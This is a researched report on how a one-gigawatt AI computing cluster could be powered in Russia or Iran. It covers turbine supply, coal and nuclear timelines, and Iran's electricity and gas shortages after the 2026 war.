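Russia makes almost 20 types of gas turbine engine, with outputs from 2 to 170 MW, the Industry Ministry told ПРАЙМ in October 2026. Two of them are large enough for a big power station.

The state-owned United Engine Corporation builds the GTD-110M gas turbine at its factory in Rybinsk, north of Moscow. The turbine produces 115 MW at 36% efficiency. The factory finished its fourth production unit in July 2026, after a three-day test at full power, according to EnergyLand's *Ростех изготовил четвертую серийную турбину ГТД-110М для ТЭК*. The factory makes two a year.

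A prototype of the GTD-110M gas turbine broke up during trials in December 2017. The design's record since then is better but short. *Первая серийная турбина большой мощности ГТД-110М наработала 12 тыс. часов* (Сухоруков, 2026) reports that the first serial machine had run for 12,000 hours by June 2026, with no serious trouble that the maker disclosed. That equals about 16 months of continuous running, longer than most training runs, but it is the record of one machine. The corporation is still working to extend the design's service life to 125,000 hours and to shorten its repairs.

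The larger model, the GTE-170, comes from Power Machines (Силовые машины) in St Petersburg. It derives from a 1980s Siemens design that the company once built under licence, so its basic layout is well proven. An updated version, the GTE-170.2, raises the output by 16 MW to 171 MW and the efficiency to 35.1%. Power Machines had tested the first one and was preparing to ship it in October 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *"Силовые машины" испытали и готовят к отгрузке турбину ГТЭ-170.2* (2026). The company said it had turned the rotor with a slow electric drive on the assembly stand, but did not mention running the turbine on gas. The new version will probably first burn fuel at the customer's power station, and a first machine often needs months of adjustment.

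In a combined-cycle plant, each GTE-170.2 and its share of the steam turbine would produce about 256 MW:

171 MW × 1.5 = 256 MW

1,000 MW ÷ 256 MW = about 4 gas turbines

Four large turbines would leave no reserve for regular maintenance shutdowns or unexpected trips, so a plant with no grid connection would need about six. With the grid as a backup, four or five would be enough. A plant built around the GTD-110M would need six turbines running at once, which is three years of production at the current rate.

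A 300 MW turbine would halve the number of machines needed, but Power Machines has only a preliminary design. Its chief executive, Alexei Podkolzin, said in ПРАЙМ's *"Силовые машины" обсуждают новую газовую турбину на 300 МВт* (2026) that the company was still studying demand. A reliable 300 MW machine is unlikely before the 2030s.

### How long the Russian queue is

Officials disagree about how far behind the factories are. On 30 November 2026 Andrei Maksimov, a department director at the Energy Ministry, told a meeting at the upper house of parliament that Power Machines was late with 30 of its 36 contracted turbines. He said that equipment, more than credit, was the main obstacle to new power stations. The headline of ПРАЙМ's *"Силмаш" задерживает сроки поставки 30 газотурбин из 36 законтрактованных* (2026) calls them gas turbines, but the article quotes Maksimov as saying only "turbines".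 Коммерсантъ's *Минэнерго сообщило о задержке поставок 30 турбин «Силовыми машинами»* (2026) does not specify the type either.

The difference matters because Power Machines makes more steam turbines than gas turbines. Two days later the Industry Ministry replied that the company had taken all the necessary measures, and it gave ПРАЙМ these delivery figures:

| Year | Gas turbines | Steam turbines |
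|---|---|---|
| 2025, delivered | 2 | 6 |
| 2026, expected | 6 | 10 |
| 2027, expected | 8 | 15 |

At the 2027 rate, Power Machines would need four and a half years to build the 36 turbines if all were gas turbines, or about a year and a half if some were steam turbines. It is more likely that some were steam turbines, since in June the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, had counted only four late gas turbines. Both ministries may also be right, but using different schedules. Alikhanov said in September that deliveries were following schedules revised in 2025, and a turbine can be on time by the new schedule but very late by the original contract.

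Production figures are a poor guide to when a customer will get a turbine. Alikhanov told ПРАЙМ that Russian companies made seven large gas turbines in 2025 and would make seven more in 2026. Yet Power Machines delivered only two in 2025, and the Rybinsk factory makes about two a year. The rest may have been finished but not yet shipped.

The government wants 12 large gas turbines a year by 2029. Power Machines is adding machine tools and workers, but its investment budget for 2026 is only 18 billion roubles (about $220 million), and Podkolzin said it might fall in 2027. Export controls on advanced machine tools also make rapid expansion harder.

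An ordinary customer who ordered turbines now would probably wait until around 2030. In September Alikhanov was planning an extra round of bidding for gas turbine projects to start in 2029–2031, according to the state broadcaster's website Вести.ru (2026), which suggests roughly when the next unreserved turbines will be available. A cluster with the president's support could get turbines sooner. But the six it needs would be three-quarters of what Power Machines expects to deliver in 2027, and the regions that lost them would wait longer for power stations they already need.

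The Rybinsk factory might offer a way around the queue. Andrei Vorobyov, who runs the engineering arm of United Engine Corporation, told ПРАЙМ in September that the factory was ready to make more GTD-110Ms but lacked firm orders. He said many companies declare a need for turbines but few sign contracts. A funded order for six or more would be the kind he was asking for. Filling it would still take time, because the factory makes two turbines a year and could not quickly double its output.

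### Turbines from abroad

Western gas turbines are scarce even for customers who can buy them legally. Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, said in November 2026 that demand from data centres had pushed the wait for gas turbines to four or five years, according to РБК's *Дмитриев назвал ограничения для роста числа ЦОДов в мире* (2026). GE Vernova, the power equipment company that split from General Electric, has an order backlog of $197 billion, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

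A Russian buyer would have to find an intermediary willing to wait in that queue and then divert the turbines. Such a diversion happened in 2017, when four Siemens turbines sold for a power station in southern Russia turned up in Crimea, in breach of EU sanctions. Turbine makers have since become more careful, and a machine weighing about 300 tonnes is much harder to hide than a crate of accelerators. The second-hand market would help little, because data centre developers elsewhere are already buying used turbines and converting retired aircraft engines, according to Открытые системы (2026), a Russian technology publisher citing Reuters.

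Iran is an unlikely but real alternative source of turbines. Its main turbine maker, Mapna, builds a turbine of about 185 MW that is derived from the same Siemens design as the GTE-170. In October 2022 an Iranian gas industry official announced a contract to supply Russia with 40 turbines, but there is little public evidence that many arrived. Iran is short of electricity and has war damage to repair, so its government has good reason to keep new turbines at home.

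Chinese companies have more capacity, but much of it depends on Western licences. Shanghai Electric, Dongfang Electric and Harbin Electric learned to make large gas turbines from European, Japanese and American partners, who can object to a sale to Russia. China has fewer designs of its own. Dongfang's 50 MW G50 has been in commercial use since 2023, and a 300 MW Chinese turbine first burned fuel in 2024. A plant using G50s would need about 14 of them, plus their steam turbines. The makers would also risk American secondary sanctions just as their sales outside China are starting to grow.

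### Many small machines

A builder in a hurry could use many small generators. Gas piston engines are the most practical choice. They work like very large car engines, reach efficiencies of over 40%, and come in sizes from about 1 MW to 10 MW or more. The best European makers have left Russia, but Chinese companies sell engines of 1 to 4 MW. The table compares how many machines would have to run at once to supply one gigawatt, not counting spares.

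| Machine | Output of each | Machines running for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| GTE-170.2, combined cycle | 256 MW with steam | 4 |
| GTD-110M, combined cycle | about 172 MW with steam | 6 |
| Chinese G50, combined cycle | about 75 MW with steam | 14 |
| Russian aircraft-type turbine | 25 MW | 40 |
| Russian GTD-6/RM turbine set | about 6 MW | about 170 |
| Large gas piston engine | 4 MW | 250 |
| Medium gas piston engine | 2 MW | 500 |

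Using many small engines makes the power supply more reliable. If one of 250 engines stops, the site loses 0.4% of its power, and a 10% reserve of 25 more engines covers breakdowns and maintenance. The builder can also start up the site in stages as engines arrive. But 275 engines need many oil changes, spark plugs and mechanics, and the supplier of spare parts could cut the site off later. The site would burn around 2 bcm of gas a year.

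Russia's own small turbines are much more mature than its large ones. Engines from Perm in the Urals, mostly derived from aircraft designs, have together run for over 50 million hours at energy sites, according to EnergyLand's *Наработка установок ОДК-Авиадвигатель и ОДК-Пермские моторы на объектах ТЭК превысила 50 млн*. Many drive gas compressors. The pipelines to Europe now carry far less gas, so some of the engines at compressor stations must be idle, and a determined government could refit them to drive generators. The work would be slow and piecemeal, but it would need no foreign supplier.

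ServerNews reported that United Engine Corporation began marketing GTD-6/RM generator sets to data centres in July 2026. By September the company reported growing interest. The sets suit sites of a few tens of megawatts. Russian projects are slow even at that scale. Andrei Medvedev, owner of the generator company PSM, told Kommersant in August that building one's own generation in Russia still took a long time.

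Using existing gas plants might be quicker than building a new one. Russia's thermal power stations run on average at slightly less than half their installed capacity. The largest, Surgut-2 in West Siberia, is rated at about 5,600 MW and is close to the gas fields. A cluster beside it would need a substation and power lines but no new turbines. The grid operator would still have to show that the region could spare a gigawatt on its coldest day.

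### The coal-region programme

The government has until the end of 2026 to approve the data centre programme that Putin ordered for the Kuzbass and Yakutia. The first progress report is due by 15 January 2027, and further reports are due every year after that, according to Вести.ru. The passage quoted in VSE42.RU's *Решение президента: в Кузбассе всё-таки построят дата-центры в угольных разрезах* (2026) sets no capacity, budget or opening date, and it does not require the data centres to use coal power, although coal is the obvious fuel in both regions.

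The order is more about security and jobs than AI training. In October drones hit three Yandex data centres in western Russia, and the Kuzbass authorities then presented a plan to put data centres in worked-out coal pits. Russian coal companies are also losing money on exports and would welcome a new customer at home. A programme written in about five weeks will probably consist of modest sites attached to existing power stations. A gigawatt cluster could be added later.

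Coal itself would be no constraint. At 38% efficiency and 23 megajoules of heat per kilogram, the cluster would need about 3.6 million tonnes a year:

8.76 TWh ÷ 0.38 = 23 TWh of heat, or 83 million gigajoules

83 million gigajoules ÷ 23 gigajoules per tonne = 3.6 million tonnes

The Kuzbass mines about 200 million tonnes of coal a year, so this is less than 2% of its output. Two trains a day could carry it, and a plant beside the mine would not need the railway.

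Power stations are a harder problem, because neither the Kuzbass nor Yakutia could spare a gigawatt from its existing plants. The two largest coal plants in the Kuzbass can each generate about 1,300 MW, but the region's mines and steelworks already use much of that, and the region usually imports some electricity from neighbouring regions. Yakutia's main coal plant, at Neryungri, is rated at 570 MW, and its planned extension is meant largely to power the railways to the Pacific.

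A new coal plant needs boilers and steam turbines, which Russian factories have made for decades without much foreign help. But deliveries of steam turbines have run up to two years late, Maksimov said, and generating companies gave up 2 gigawatts of modernization projects as a result. A cluster would need about five new units of 225 MW each. Design, boilers and construction usually take six years or more, so a plant the government approved in early 2027 would be unlikely to reach full power before 2033.

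### Nuclear plants

Rosatom, the state nuclear company, already runs a data centre next to the Kalinin nuclear plant north-west of Moscow. It was designed for 48 MW, about a twentieth of the power of a gigawatt cluster, but it shows that the company can connect a data centre directly to a nuclear site.

Putin described a larger plan at a Moscow AI conference in November 2025. Large reactors would power research and other preparatory work, while small plants would go wherever users needed quick answers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia's AI, says Putin*. Training fits the description of preparatory work, so under this plan a gigawatt cluster would belong beside large reactors. Putin also promised serial production of small floating and land-based plants, but gave no date. He said Russia would build 38 new reactors over two decades.

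Russia had 34 working reactors and seven under construction on 1 October 2026, according to World Nuclear Association's *Russia*. One large unit of about 1,200 MW could power the whole cluster, but it has to shut down for about a month every 12 to 18 months to refuel. During that time, the site would need power from the grid or neighbouring reactors.

A large new reactor takes most of a decade to build. Builders started the first reactor at Kursk II in spring 2018 and connected it to the grid in December 2025. The second, begun in April 2019, is still under construction. Rosatom said in July that it had 18 further units at nine sites at various stages of preparation. If it dedicated one of these to a cluster and poured the first concrete in 2028, the reactor would enter service around 2035 or 2036 at the same pace.

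A reactor already under construction would supply power sooner. Construction of the third unit at Leningrad II, near St Petersburg, began in March 2024 and would finish in late 2031 at the pace of construction at Kursk. But Rosatom needs that unit to replace an old one. The last two Soviet reactors at Leningrad and the last one at Kursk are licensed only until 2030, so most of the large reactors now under construction will replace lost capacity and add little spare power.

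The most promising nuclear site may be in the Leningrad region, where electricity, like gas, has lost an export market. Until May 2022 Russia sold Finland about 8 TWh of electricity a year, close to what the cluster would need, through a link near Vyborg that could carry about 1,400 MW. The region has the Leningrad nuclear plant and the end of the pipelines that fed Nord Stream, which could supply backup gas turbines. Other customers have taken up some of the freed electricity since 2022, so the grid operator might not release a full gigawatt, but few places in Russia have both idle gas and recently idle power.

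Small reactors are much further from supplying a gigawatt. Russia's only floating plant, the *Akademik Lomonosov* in the Arctic port of Pevek, produces 70 MW. Its first successor, for the Baimsky copper mine in the Far East, was still under construction four years after work began in August 2022. That unit has two reactors with a combined output of about 106 MW, so a gigawatt cluster would need ten of them. Rosatom is also preparing a 55 MW land-based plant at Ust-Kuyga in Yakutia, with a stated date of 2028. That date looks doubtful, because the World Nuclear Association did not yet list the plant as under construction in October 2026. A gigawatt would take 18 or 19 of these plants. If serial production began around 2030 and delivered 100 MW a year, the cluster would be complete in about 2040.

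### Earliest dates for one gigawatt

Unless the table says otherwise, the estimates below assume that the government decides in early 2027 and gives the project priority. Each date is for the full gigawatt. All the new plants would have a grid connection as a backup, except the bank of engines, which would have spare engines instead.

| Route | Main equipment | Earliest realistic date | What sets the date |
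|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Chinese gas piston engines | 275–550 engines, including spares | 2029–2030 | Sellers' fear of secondary sanctions; work on site |
| Existing gas or nuclear plant | High-voltage substation and lines | 2030 | Transformers; spare power in the coldest weeks |
| New gas plant with Russian turbines, ahead of other buyers | 4–5 GTE-170.2 and steam turbines | 2030–2031 | Output of Power Machines |
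| Reactor already under construction | One unit of about 1,200 MW | 2031–2032 | Construction pace; closure of old reactors |
| New gas plant, ordinary place in the queue | 4–5 GTE-170.2 and steam turbines | 2032–2033 | Existing turbine contracts |
| Western turbines through intermediaries | 3 or more large turbines | 2033 | World waiting time of four to five years |
| New coal plant in the Kuzbass | About five 225 MW units | 2033–2034 | Boilers, steam turbines and construction |
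| New large reactor | One unit of about 1,200 MW | 2035–2036 | Construction time of seven to eight years |
| Floating or small land-based reactors | 10 floating plants or 19 land-based ones | About 2040 | No serial production yet |

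## Why electricity in Iran is cheap and short

Iran generated about 399 TWh of electricity and produced about 265 bcm of gas in 2025, according to Energy Institute figures cited in *Iran's energy growth slows to a crawl as demand races ahead* (Khatinoglu, 2026). A one-gigawatt cluster running at full load all year would use about 2% of that electricity. But Iran already cuts off power to homes and factories in summer, when it has too few working power plants, and in winter, when the plants have too little gas.

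### From subsidy to blackout

Iranian governments have kept energy bills well below the cost of supply for decades, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran faces a new energy imbalance, but its options are limited*. Much of the subsidy comes through underpriced fuel. At 38% efficiency, a power plant burns about 0.26 cubic metres of gas per kilowatt-hour. At an illustrative export price of 20 US cents per cubic metre, that gas would be worth about 5 cents, roughly ten times what an Iranian plant receives for the electricity.

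At such prices, customers have little reason to save power. The grid also gains up to a million new customers a year, according to Global Voices' *Iran faces twin crises* (2025). Umud Shokri, an energy analyst, puts annual growth at 7% for consumption and only 2% for generation. Customers cannot use power that isn't generated, so the 7% is best read as growth in what they would use if the supply never failed.

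Low tariffs also leave the state unable to pay the companies that generate the power. By September 2024 it owed private power plants more than 900 trillion rials, according to Iran International (2024). That was worth about $1.5 billion at the market exchange rate then, but only $300 million today. Imported spare parts cost as many dollars as before, so an owner still waiting for the money could now buy only a fifth as many with it.

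Power plant owners who are not paid put off repairs and build little, and the state has not made up the shortfall. The Energy Ministry spent about $1.52 billion on power plants between August 2024 and February 2026 (Baghishov, 2026, *Iran's Ministry of Energy reveals investment in power plant development*). At roughly $800 per kilowatt, that would buy less than 2 gigawatts of new gas plant. About 30% of the country's power plants are ageing, the head of Tavanir, the state electricity company, said in Iran Daily's *Minister warns of 20,000 MW deficit amid power sector challenges*.

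Shokri (2025), in *Iran's Energy Dilemma*, blames the electricity shortage on a combination of mismanagement, subsidies, corruption and sanctions. Sanctions make foreign loans and turbine parts hard to get, but if they were lifted, selling electricity below cost would still lose money.

The government is afraid to raise prices quickly. When it raised the price of petrol in November 2019, nationwide protests followed, and security forces crushed them, killing many people. Esmail Saghab Esfahani, the vice-president responsible for energy efficiency, told reporters around the start of June 2026 that raising energy prices was "not feasible" under current economic conditions.

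### What customers pay

Iran's electricity price depends on the type of customer, the region, the season, the hour and the amount used. In 2024 electricity at peak hours cost 2.5 times the normal rate, and households had a discount between midnight and 6 a.m., according to the Tehran newspaper Hamshahri. In the hottest regions the monthly allowance was 3,000 kilowatt-hours, and households that used no more than half of it paid nothing. Half the allowance is well above the average monthly consumption of an American home. The heaviest users can pay up to 45 times the standard price.

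The prices paid to generators are a useful guide to the general level of electricity prices. In 2025 the grid paid small generators 3,580, 6,510 or 12,371 rials per kilowatt-hour, depending on the time of day, according to IREMA's *Notification of Electricity Purchase Tariffs from Industrial Power Plants* (2025). In spring 2026 the average price that power plants received was 84.9% higher than a year earlier, according to the Statistical Centre of Iran's *شاخص قيمت توليدكننده بخش برق بهار 1405* (2026). The table assumes the same increase for small generators and uses the late November market rate of 3 million rials to the dollar from Naharnet's *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026).

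| Customer or seller | Price or bill in rials | In US money |
|---|---|---|
| Household in a hot region, using up to half its allowance (2024 rule) | free | 0 |
| Welding workshop near Tehran, whole monthly bill (June 2026) | about 120 million | $40 |
| Small generator, cheapest hours | about 6,600 per kWh | 0.22 cents |
| Small generator, normal hours | about 12,000 per kWh | 0.40 cents |
| Small generator, peak hours | about 22,900 per kWh | 0.76 cents |

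Ordinary households probably pay less than half a cent per kilowatt-hour, since their bills do not cover the cost of supply. Even the peak price for generators is less than half the Siberian wholesale price of 1.7 cents.

Large factories sometimes pay far more than the domestic tariff for electricity imported from Turkey and Azerbaijan, which the government allowed them to buy in May 2025. The Turkish link can carry 500 MW, and Azerbaijan was expected to supply 140 MW that summer, according to Shokri. The combined 640 MW would not be enough to power a gigawatt cluster.

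Electricity does not feel cheap to Iranians. The workshop's bill had tripled from the previous year, and by August household bills had also risen several-fold, according to Radio Svoboda's *Рахунки за електроенергію в Ірані зросли в кілька разів* (2026). The workshop's bill is nearly three-quarters of the monthly minimum wage, which is about 166 million rials, or $87 at the July exchange rate that DW (2026) used and $55 now.

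These increases have done little to close the gap between tariffs and costs, because the rial keeps falling. Between June and late November it lost more than two-fifths of its value against the dollar. Tariffs would have had to rise by about 70% over that period just to cover the same imported parts.

### Why 94 gigawatts yield far less

Iran had about 94,000 MW of installed capacity in 2024, according to a breakdown by the Tehran economist Amirreza Etasi in Asia Times. Thermal plants, nearly all of them gas-fired, made up about 75,000 MW, dams 13,120 MW, solar farms 1,200 MW and the Bushehr nuclear plant about 1,000 MW. The research centre of Iran's parliament expected only 68,420 MW to be available in the summer of 2026.

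Drought explains a large part of the difference. Iran's dams generated 34 TWh in 2019, 23 TWh in 2023 and 12 TWh in 2025, about a tenth of what their turbines could produce with unlimited water. Tavanir said in 2025 that it could use only a third of the dams' capacity. Most of the largest dams are in one province, Khuzestan, so a drought there can sharply reduce their combined output.

The 2026 war took out another 4,200 MW. If the dams did no better in 2026 than in 2025, a rough account looks like this:

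94,000 MW − 8,700 MW (drought) − 4,200 MW (war) = 81,100 MW

81,100 MW − 68,420 MW = about 12,700 MW still missing

Heat and breakdowns probably account for most of the rest. Makers rate gas turbines at an air temperature of 15°C. Hot air is thinner, so at 40°C a turbine takes in less of it and produces roughly 15% less than its rated output, just when air conditioners need the most power. Old machines also fail more often in the heat. New plants have made up some of the loss. Thermal capacity passed 78,000 MW in 2025, according to Trend's *Iranian thermal power plants turn up dial on electricity output*.

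Commentators often add low efficiency to the list of causes. The average thermal plant in Iran turns less than 40% of its fuel's heat into electricity, according to Shokri. That does not reduce the number of megawatts a plant can deliver, but it raises the amount of gas it needs. Gas supplies about 86% of Iran's electricity, or 343 TWh in 2025:

343 TWh ÷ 0.38 = about 900 TWh of heat, or 90 bcm of gas

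343 TWh ÷ 0.55 = about 620 TWh of heat, or 62 bcm of gas

If Iran used modern combined-cycle plants throughout, it could generate the same electricity with about 28 bcm less gas a year. The officially reported gas shortage before the war was 45 bcm.

Shokri estimates that Iran's old power network loses up to 13% of its electricity. A 13% loss on 399 TWh would be 52 TWh a year, about six times what a gigawatt cluster would use.

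### How large the summer deficit is

The energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, said in 2025 that air conditioners and other cooling systems add about 35,000 MW to summer demand. That is more than two-fifths of the summer peak.

In June, the Iranian parliament's research centre published its estimate of the 2026 electricity shortfall at peak demand. Under what it called a realistic scenario, all sources together could supply at most 68,420 MW at one moment, against a peak above 81,000 MW, leaving a deficit of 13,640 MW, according to Iran International's *War damage adds new strain to Iran's blackout-prone power grid* (2026). The supply and the deficit add up to a peak of 82,060 MW, so the centre expected supply to meet about five-sixths of demand in the worst hour.

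Other estimates are much higher. In September 2024 the Iran Power Plants Association, which represents generating companies, forecast a deficit of up to 26,000 MW for the summer of 2025. Shokri gives 25,000 MW for the same summer. The association said its figure was over 30% of peak demand, which implies a peak below 87,000 MW and supply below 61,000 MW.

| Estimate | Summer | Supply | Peak demand | Deficit |
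|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Plants Association | 2025 | under 61,000 MW (implied) | under 87,000 MW (implied) | 26,000 MW |
| Energy minister | 2025 | 65,000 MW | 85,000 MW | over 20,000 MW |
| Parliament's research centre | 2026 | 68,420 MW | 82,060 MW (implied) | 13,640 MW |

The association and the minister disagreed mainly about supply. The association made its forecast nine months ahead to warn of what would happen without urgent action. Its members also wanted the state to pay its debts, which gave them a reason to stress the danger.

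Part of the remaining difference arises because the figures cover different years. The centre's peak demand for 2026 is about 3,000 MW below the minister's for 2025, and its supply is about 3,400 MW higher. Strikes on steel and petrochemical works would explain lower demand, and new plants would explain some of the extra supply. But the centre also put its 2026 deficit only about 1,100 MW below the previous year's, which implies a 2025 deficit of about 14,700 MW. It therefore seems to define the deficit in a way that gives a smaller figure than the minister's, perhaps by counting imports or leaving out demand that factories had already agreed to cut. State media were still using a figure of about 20,000 MW in July 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran adds 668 MW of generating capacity in a week* (2026).

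CTech's *Heat, war and Trump's threats push Iran toward an electricity crisis* adds the 4,200 MW lost in the war to the centre's forecast deficit, which would bring the total to nearly 18,000 MW. This probably counts the damage twice, because the centre published its forecast about two months after the heaviest bombing, when the available supply already excluded the lost plants.

The centre's figure is the best one for 2026 because it is the most recent and its parts add up. Even on this relatively low estimate, Iran would need almost 14 gigawatts of new supply before it had any power to spare for a cluster.

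### Solar power and the evening

Solar farms are the quickest plants Iran can build, and they need no gas. In May 2025 the government planned to add 30,000 MW of solar within three years, according to S&P Global's *Iran prioritizes underdeveloped solar power amid escalating energy crisis* (2025). The government meant to add 5,000 to 7,000 MW of solar and wind in a year, but only about 1,000 MW entered service. In one week of July 2026 Iran added 668 MW of generating capacity, including 70 MW of solar.

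The ministry has counted private proposals for 78,000 MW of renewable projects. But a developer must buy panels with foreign currency and sell the electricity for rials to a state that pays late.

More solar panels would reduce the afternoon shortage but not the one after sunset. Concrete and brick buildings stay hot for hours, so air conditioners keep running while solar output falls to zero. In July 2026 officials warned that outages at night were still a danger. Batteries could store some of the midday power for the evening, but supplying even 5,000 MW for five hours would take 25 gigawatt-hours of storage and cost several billion dollars.

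If solar farms supplied more of the daytime load, dam operators could save scarce water for the evening. In 2025 the dams generated 12 TWh, equivalent to running all their turbines at full power for about two and a half hours a day. In practice they could supply less than that in the evening, because farms and cities need the water at other times and low reservoirs reduce the turbines' power.

### Why the power also fails in winter

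In winter Iran has more than enough power plants but not enough fuel to run them. Without the 35,000 MW used for cooling, the forecast peak of 82,060 MW would fall to about 47,000 MW, and electric heaters add back only part of the difference.

Iran's power plants run short of gas in cold weather because homes burn so much of it. Household use often passes 700 million cubic metres a day in cold weather, according to the Financial Tribune (2025), while Iran's production in 2025 averaged about 726 million. The government supplies homes first and cuts gas to factories and power plants. Steam plants then switch to mazut, a heavy fuel oil that corrodes equipment and causes smog in cities, and many gas turbines switch to diesel. When stored fuel runs low, the plants reduce output or stop.

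The winter shortage makes the following summer worse. Plants are normally overhauled in the cooler months, but fuel shortages have disrupted that schedule. Tavanir said in 2025 that the shortages had led it to postpone some repairs and take plants out of service later, as the hot season approached.

Iran was struggling to maintain gas production before the war. Pressure is falling at South Pars, the giant offshore field that supplies most of the country's gas. Keeping up production there would require very large compression platforms, a technology that Western companies control. Iran also loses about 88 million cubic metres of gas a day to leaks, flaring and other waste, according to Iran International (2025). That is enough to run about a third of its gas-fired generation.

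### What the war damaged

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting lasted about 40 days, but strikes have continued at intervals, and the US Navy has blockaded Iranian ports since 13 April. Besides the 4,200 MW of generating capacity, the attacks damaged more than 2,000 sites on the electricity network, including lines, substations, transformers and control systems.

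The grid did not collapse. Thermal plants generated 25 TWh during the 40 days, an average of about 26,000 MW (Baghishov, *Iran estimates electricity generation volume at local thermal power plants*, 2026). On 8 April Aliabadi claimed a surplus of generating capacity (bne IntelliNews, *Iran's power grid stable but energy minister warns of summer pressure*, 2026). His claim is plausible, because spring is mild and the bombing had closed large customers. Mobarakeh Steel, one of the country's biggest factories, had stopped all production by 2 April. Iran's steel industry needs about 5,500 MW, according to SteelRadar, although its own power stations produce almost three-quarters of that.

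The damage to gas processing is more serious for the winter. Raw gas from South Pars contains water, sulphur compounds and liquid fuels, which plants on the coast at Asaluyeh must remove before the gas can enter the pipelines. Strikes in March hit these plants, so wells that still work may have nowhere to send their gas. Officials have given three very different figures for the loss:

| Official | Date in 2026 | Stated loss | Daily equivalent |
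|---|---|---|---|
| Esmail Saghab Esfahani, vice-president | 31 May | 55 bcm a year | 151 million m³ |
| Mohammad-Jafar Ghaempanah, vice-president | 20 July | 230 million m³ a day | 230 million m³ |
| Mohsen Paknejad, oil minister | August | 95 million m³ | 95 million m³ |

The three men may have been measuring different things. Ghaempanah spoke of production capacity and expected 100 million cubic metres a day to return within a few months, according to Shana (2026), the oil ministry's news service. Paknejad gave the lost production and said spare capacity had largely offset some of the damage at Asaluyeh. He promised to restore all of it by the end of September, according to The National's *Iran loses 95 million cubic metres of natural gas output* (2026). But in late November Iran was still struggling to restore its processing plants, according to The National's *Iran's President works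 in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed* (2026).

Saghab Esfahani added his 55 bcm to the earlier yearly shortage of 45 bcm, for a total of about 100 bcm, according to AvaToday's *Iran's Gas Shortfall More Than Doubles Following Damage to Energy Infrastructure* (2026). That total is probably too high because it assumes that demand stayed the same, but bombed petrochemical and steel works no longer burn the gas they used before.

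### The summer of 2026 and this winter

As expected, Iran ran short of electricity in the summer. In mid-July, average temperatures of about 41°C pushed demand above 75,500 MW, roughly 7,000 MW more than the research centre expected the country to supply. Tehran began planned blackouts, and other cities lost power without warning. Many factories faced restrictions on two days a week. Government offices were ordered to cut electricity use by 30% during working hours and 70% after closing.

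Even so, a senior official said industry was receiving 13% more electricity than a year earlier. In May 2025 the government had ordered heavy industry to cut its use by 90%, so the comparison starts from a very low base. Some large plants were also out of action, so the others could get a bigger share. Households and shops probably bore more of the shortage.

The gas shortage could reach 430 million cubic metres a day this winter, up from 300 million last winter, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Says Winter Gas Shortage May Reach 430 Million Cubic Meters* (2026). The increase of 130 million is what would remain of Ghaempanah's 230 million after the repairs he expected. Power plants use about 250 million cubic metres a day on average (90 bcm a year), so even cutting off all their gas would not cover the shortage.

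Rolling power cuts began on 22 November. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*, Mohammad Allahdad, who now heads Tavanir, blamed the fuel supply. By the end of the month, Tehran was losing power for two hours three times a week. On 1 December the distribution company announced two-hour cuts across Tehran province, rotating between districts from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., according to Anadolu's *İran'ın Tahran eyaletinde ikişer saatlik elektrik kesintisi uygulanacak*. Tavanir has warned that outages could last two hours every day if the weather gets colder. At least 11 provinces, including Tehran, could also lose heating gas unless the country uses 20% less of it.

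The shortages are adding to unemployment. A member of parliament, Nasrallah Pejmanfar, said that 600,000 people had lost their jobs in six months because of electricity shortages, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran grapples with deepening energy crisis amid war deadlock*, though the blockade and the bombing must account for some of those losses. Senior Iranian officials fear new unrest over the fuel shortage, Hafezi and Ghazi (2026) report in *Iranian leaders fret over public mood as gas shortages add to war ills*. The security forces killed thousands of people while suppressing mass protests last winter, before the war began.

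## Whether Iran could reserve a gigawatt for computing

Despite the national shortage, the Iranian government could give priority to one favoured customer, since it already decides which districts and factories lose power each day. A gigawatt cluster would take about 1.5% of the 68,420 MW available in the summer of 2026 and raise the forecast peak deficit of 13,640 MW by about 7%. At full load all year, it would use about 2% of annual generation.

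### Who would lose the power

If the government spread the extra shortage evenly, few people would notice it. A two-hour summer power cut would last about nine minutes longer. In winter, when gas runs short, the cluster's share of the shortage would be closer to 1.5%, and a two-hour cut would last about two minutes longer.

One million kilowatt-hours would supply 440 Iranian households for a year, according to Hadi Sefidmou, an official who oversees cryptocurrency mining, in Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). At that rate, the cluster would still use as much electricity as 3.9 million homes.

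Iran could not free up a gigawatt by cutting exports. It stopped selling electricity to Iraq in August 2025, when domestic demand reached 77,000 MW (Eqbali, 2025, *Iran halts power exports to Iraq due to high domestic demand*). On one day that month, total exports were only 80 MW. Khatinoglu reports that Iran imported 1.1 TWh more than it exported over the whole year.

When electricity is short, factories usually lose power. Steelworks get about a quarter of their 5,500 MW from the grid, or roughly 1,400 MW. A one-gigawatt cluster would need almost three-quarters of that amount. In July officials warned that power cuts to industry, already two days a week, could also run from the evening until midnight, according to Haberler's *İran'da sanayiye yönelik elektrik kesintisi haftada 2 güne çıkarıldı* (2026).

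Power cuts cost Iranian industry 400 trillion tomans in 2025, according to *Iran's Power Crisis Costs Industry Billions as Blackouts Deepen Economic Decline* (Amiri, 2026), published by an opposition news site. That was about $4.6 billion at the mid-2025 exchange rate, or about $300 million for each gigawatt of that summer's roughly 14,700 MW deficit. Reserving a gigawatt for computing would cost more than that if factories bore all of the extra shortage, but even $1 billion a year is modest compared with a $30 billion site. The politics are harder, because people could easily blame a blackout on a single large building that still has power.

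### Cryptocurrency mining as a test case

Iran has already argued over whether to supply electricity to cryptocurrency miners. The government legalized mining as an industry in July 2019, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Iranian Power Utility Tavanir Vows Severe Measures Against Unlicensed Crypto Miners*. Licensed miners had to register and pay the export price for electricity, although the government cut their tariff by 47% in 2020, according to the Middle East Institute. Unlicensed miners use household, farm or factory connections and pay the subsidized price, or bypass the meter, according to Ynetnews' *The black market drain*. Estimates of the unlicensed share of mining in 2021 ranged from about half (IranWire) to 85% (Fortune, 2021).

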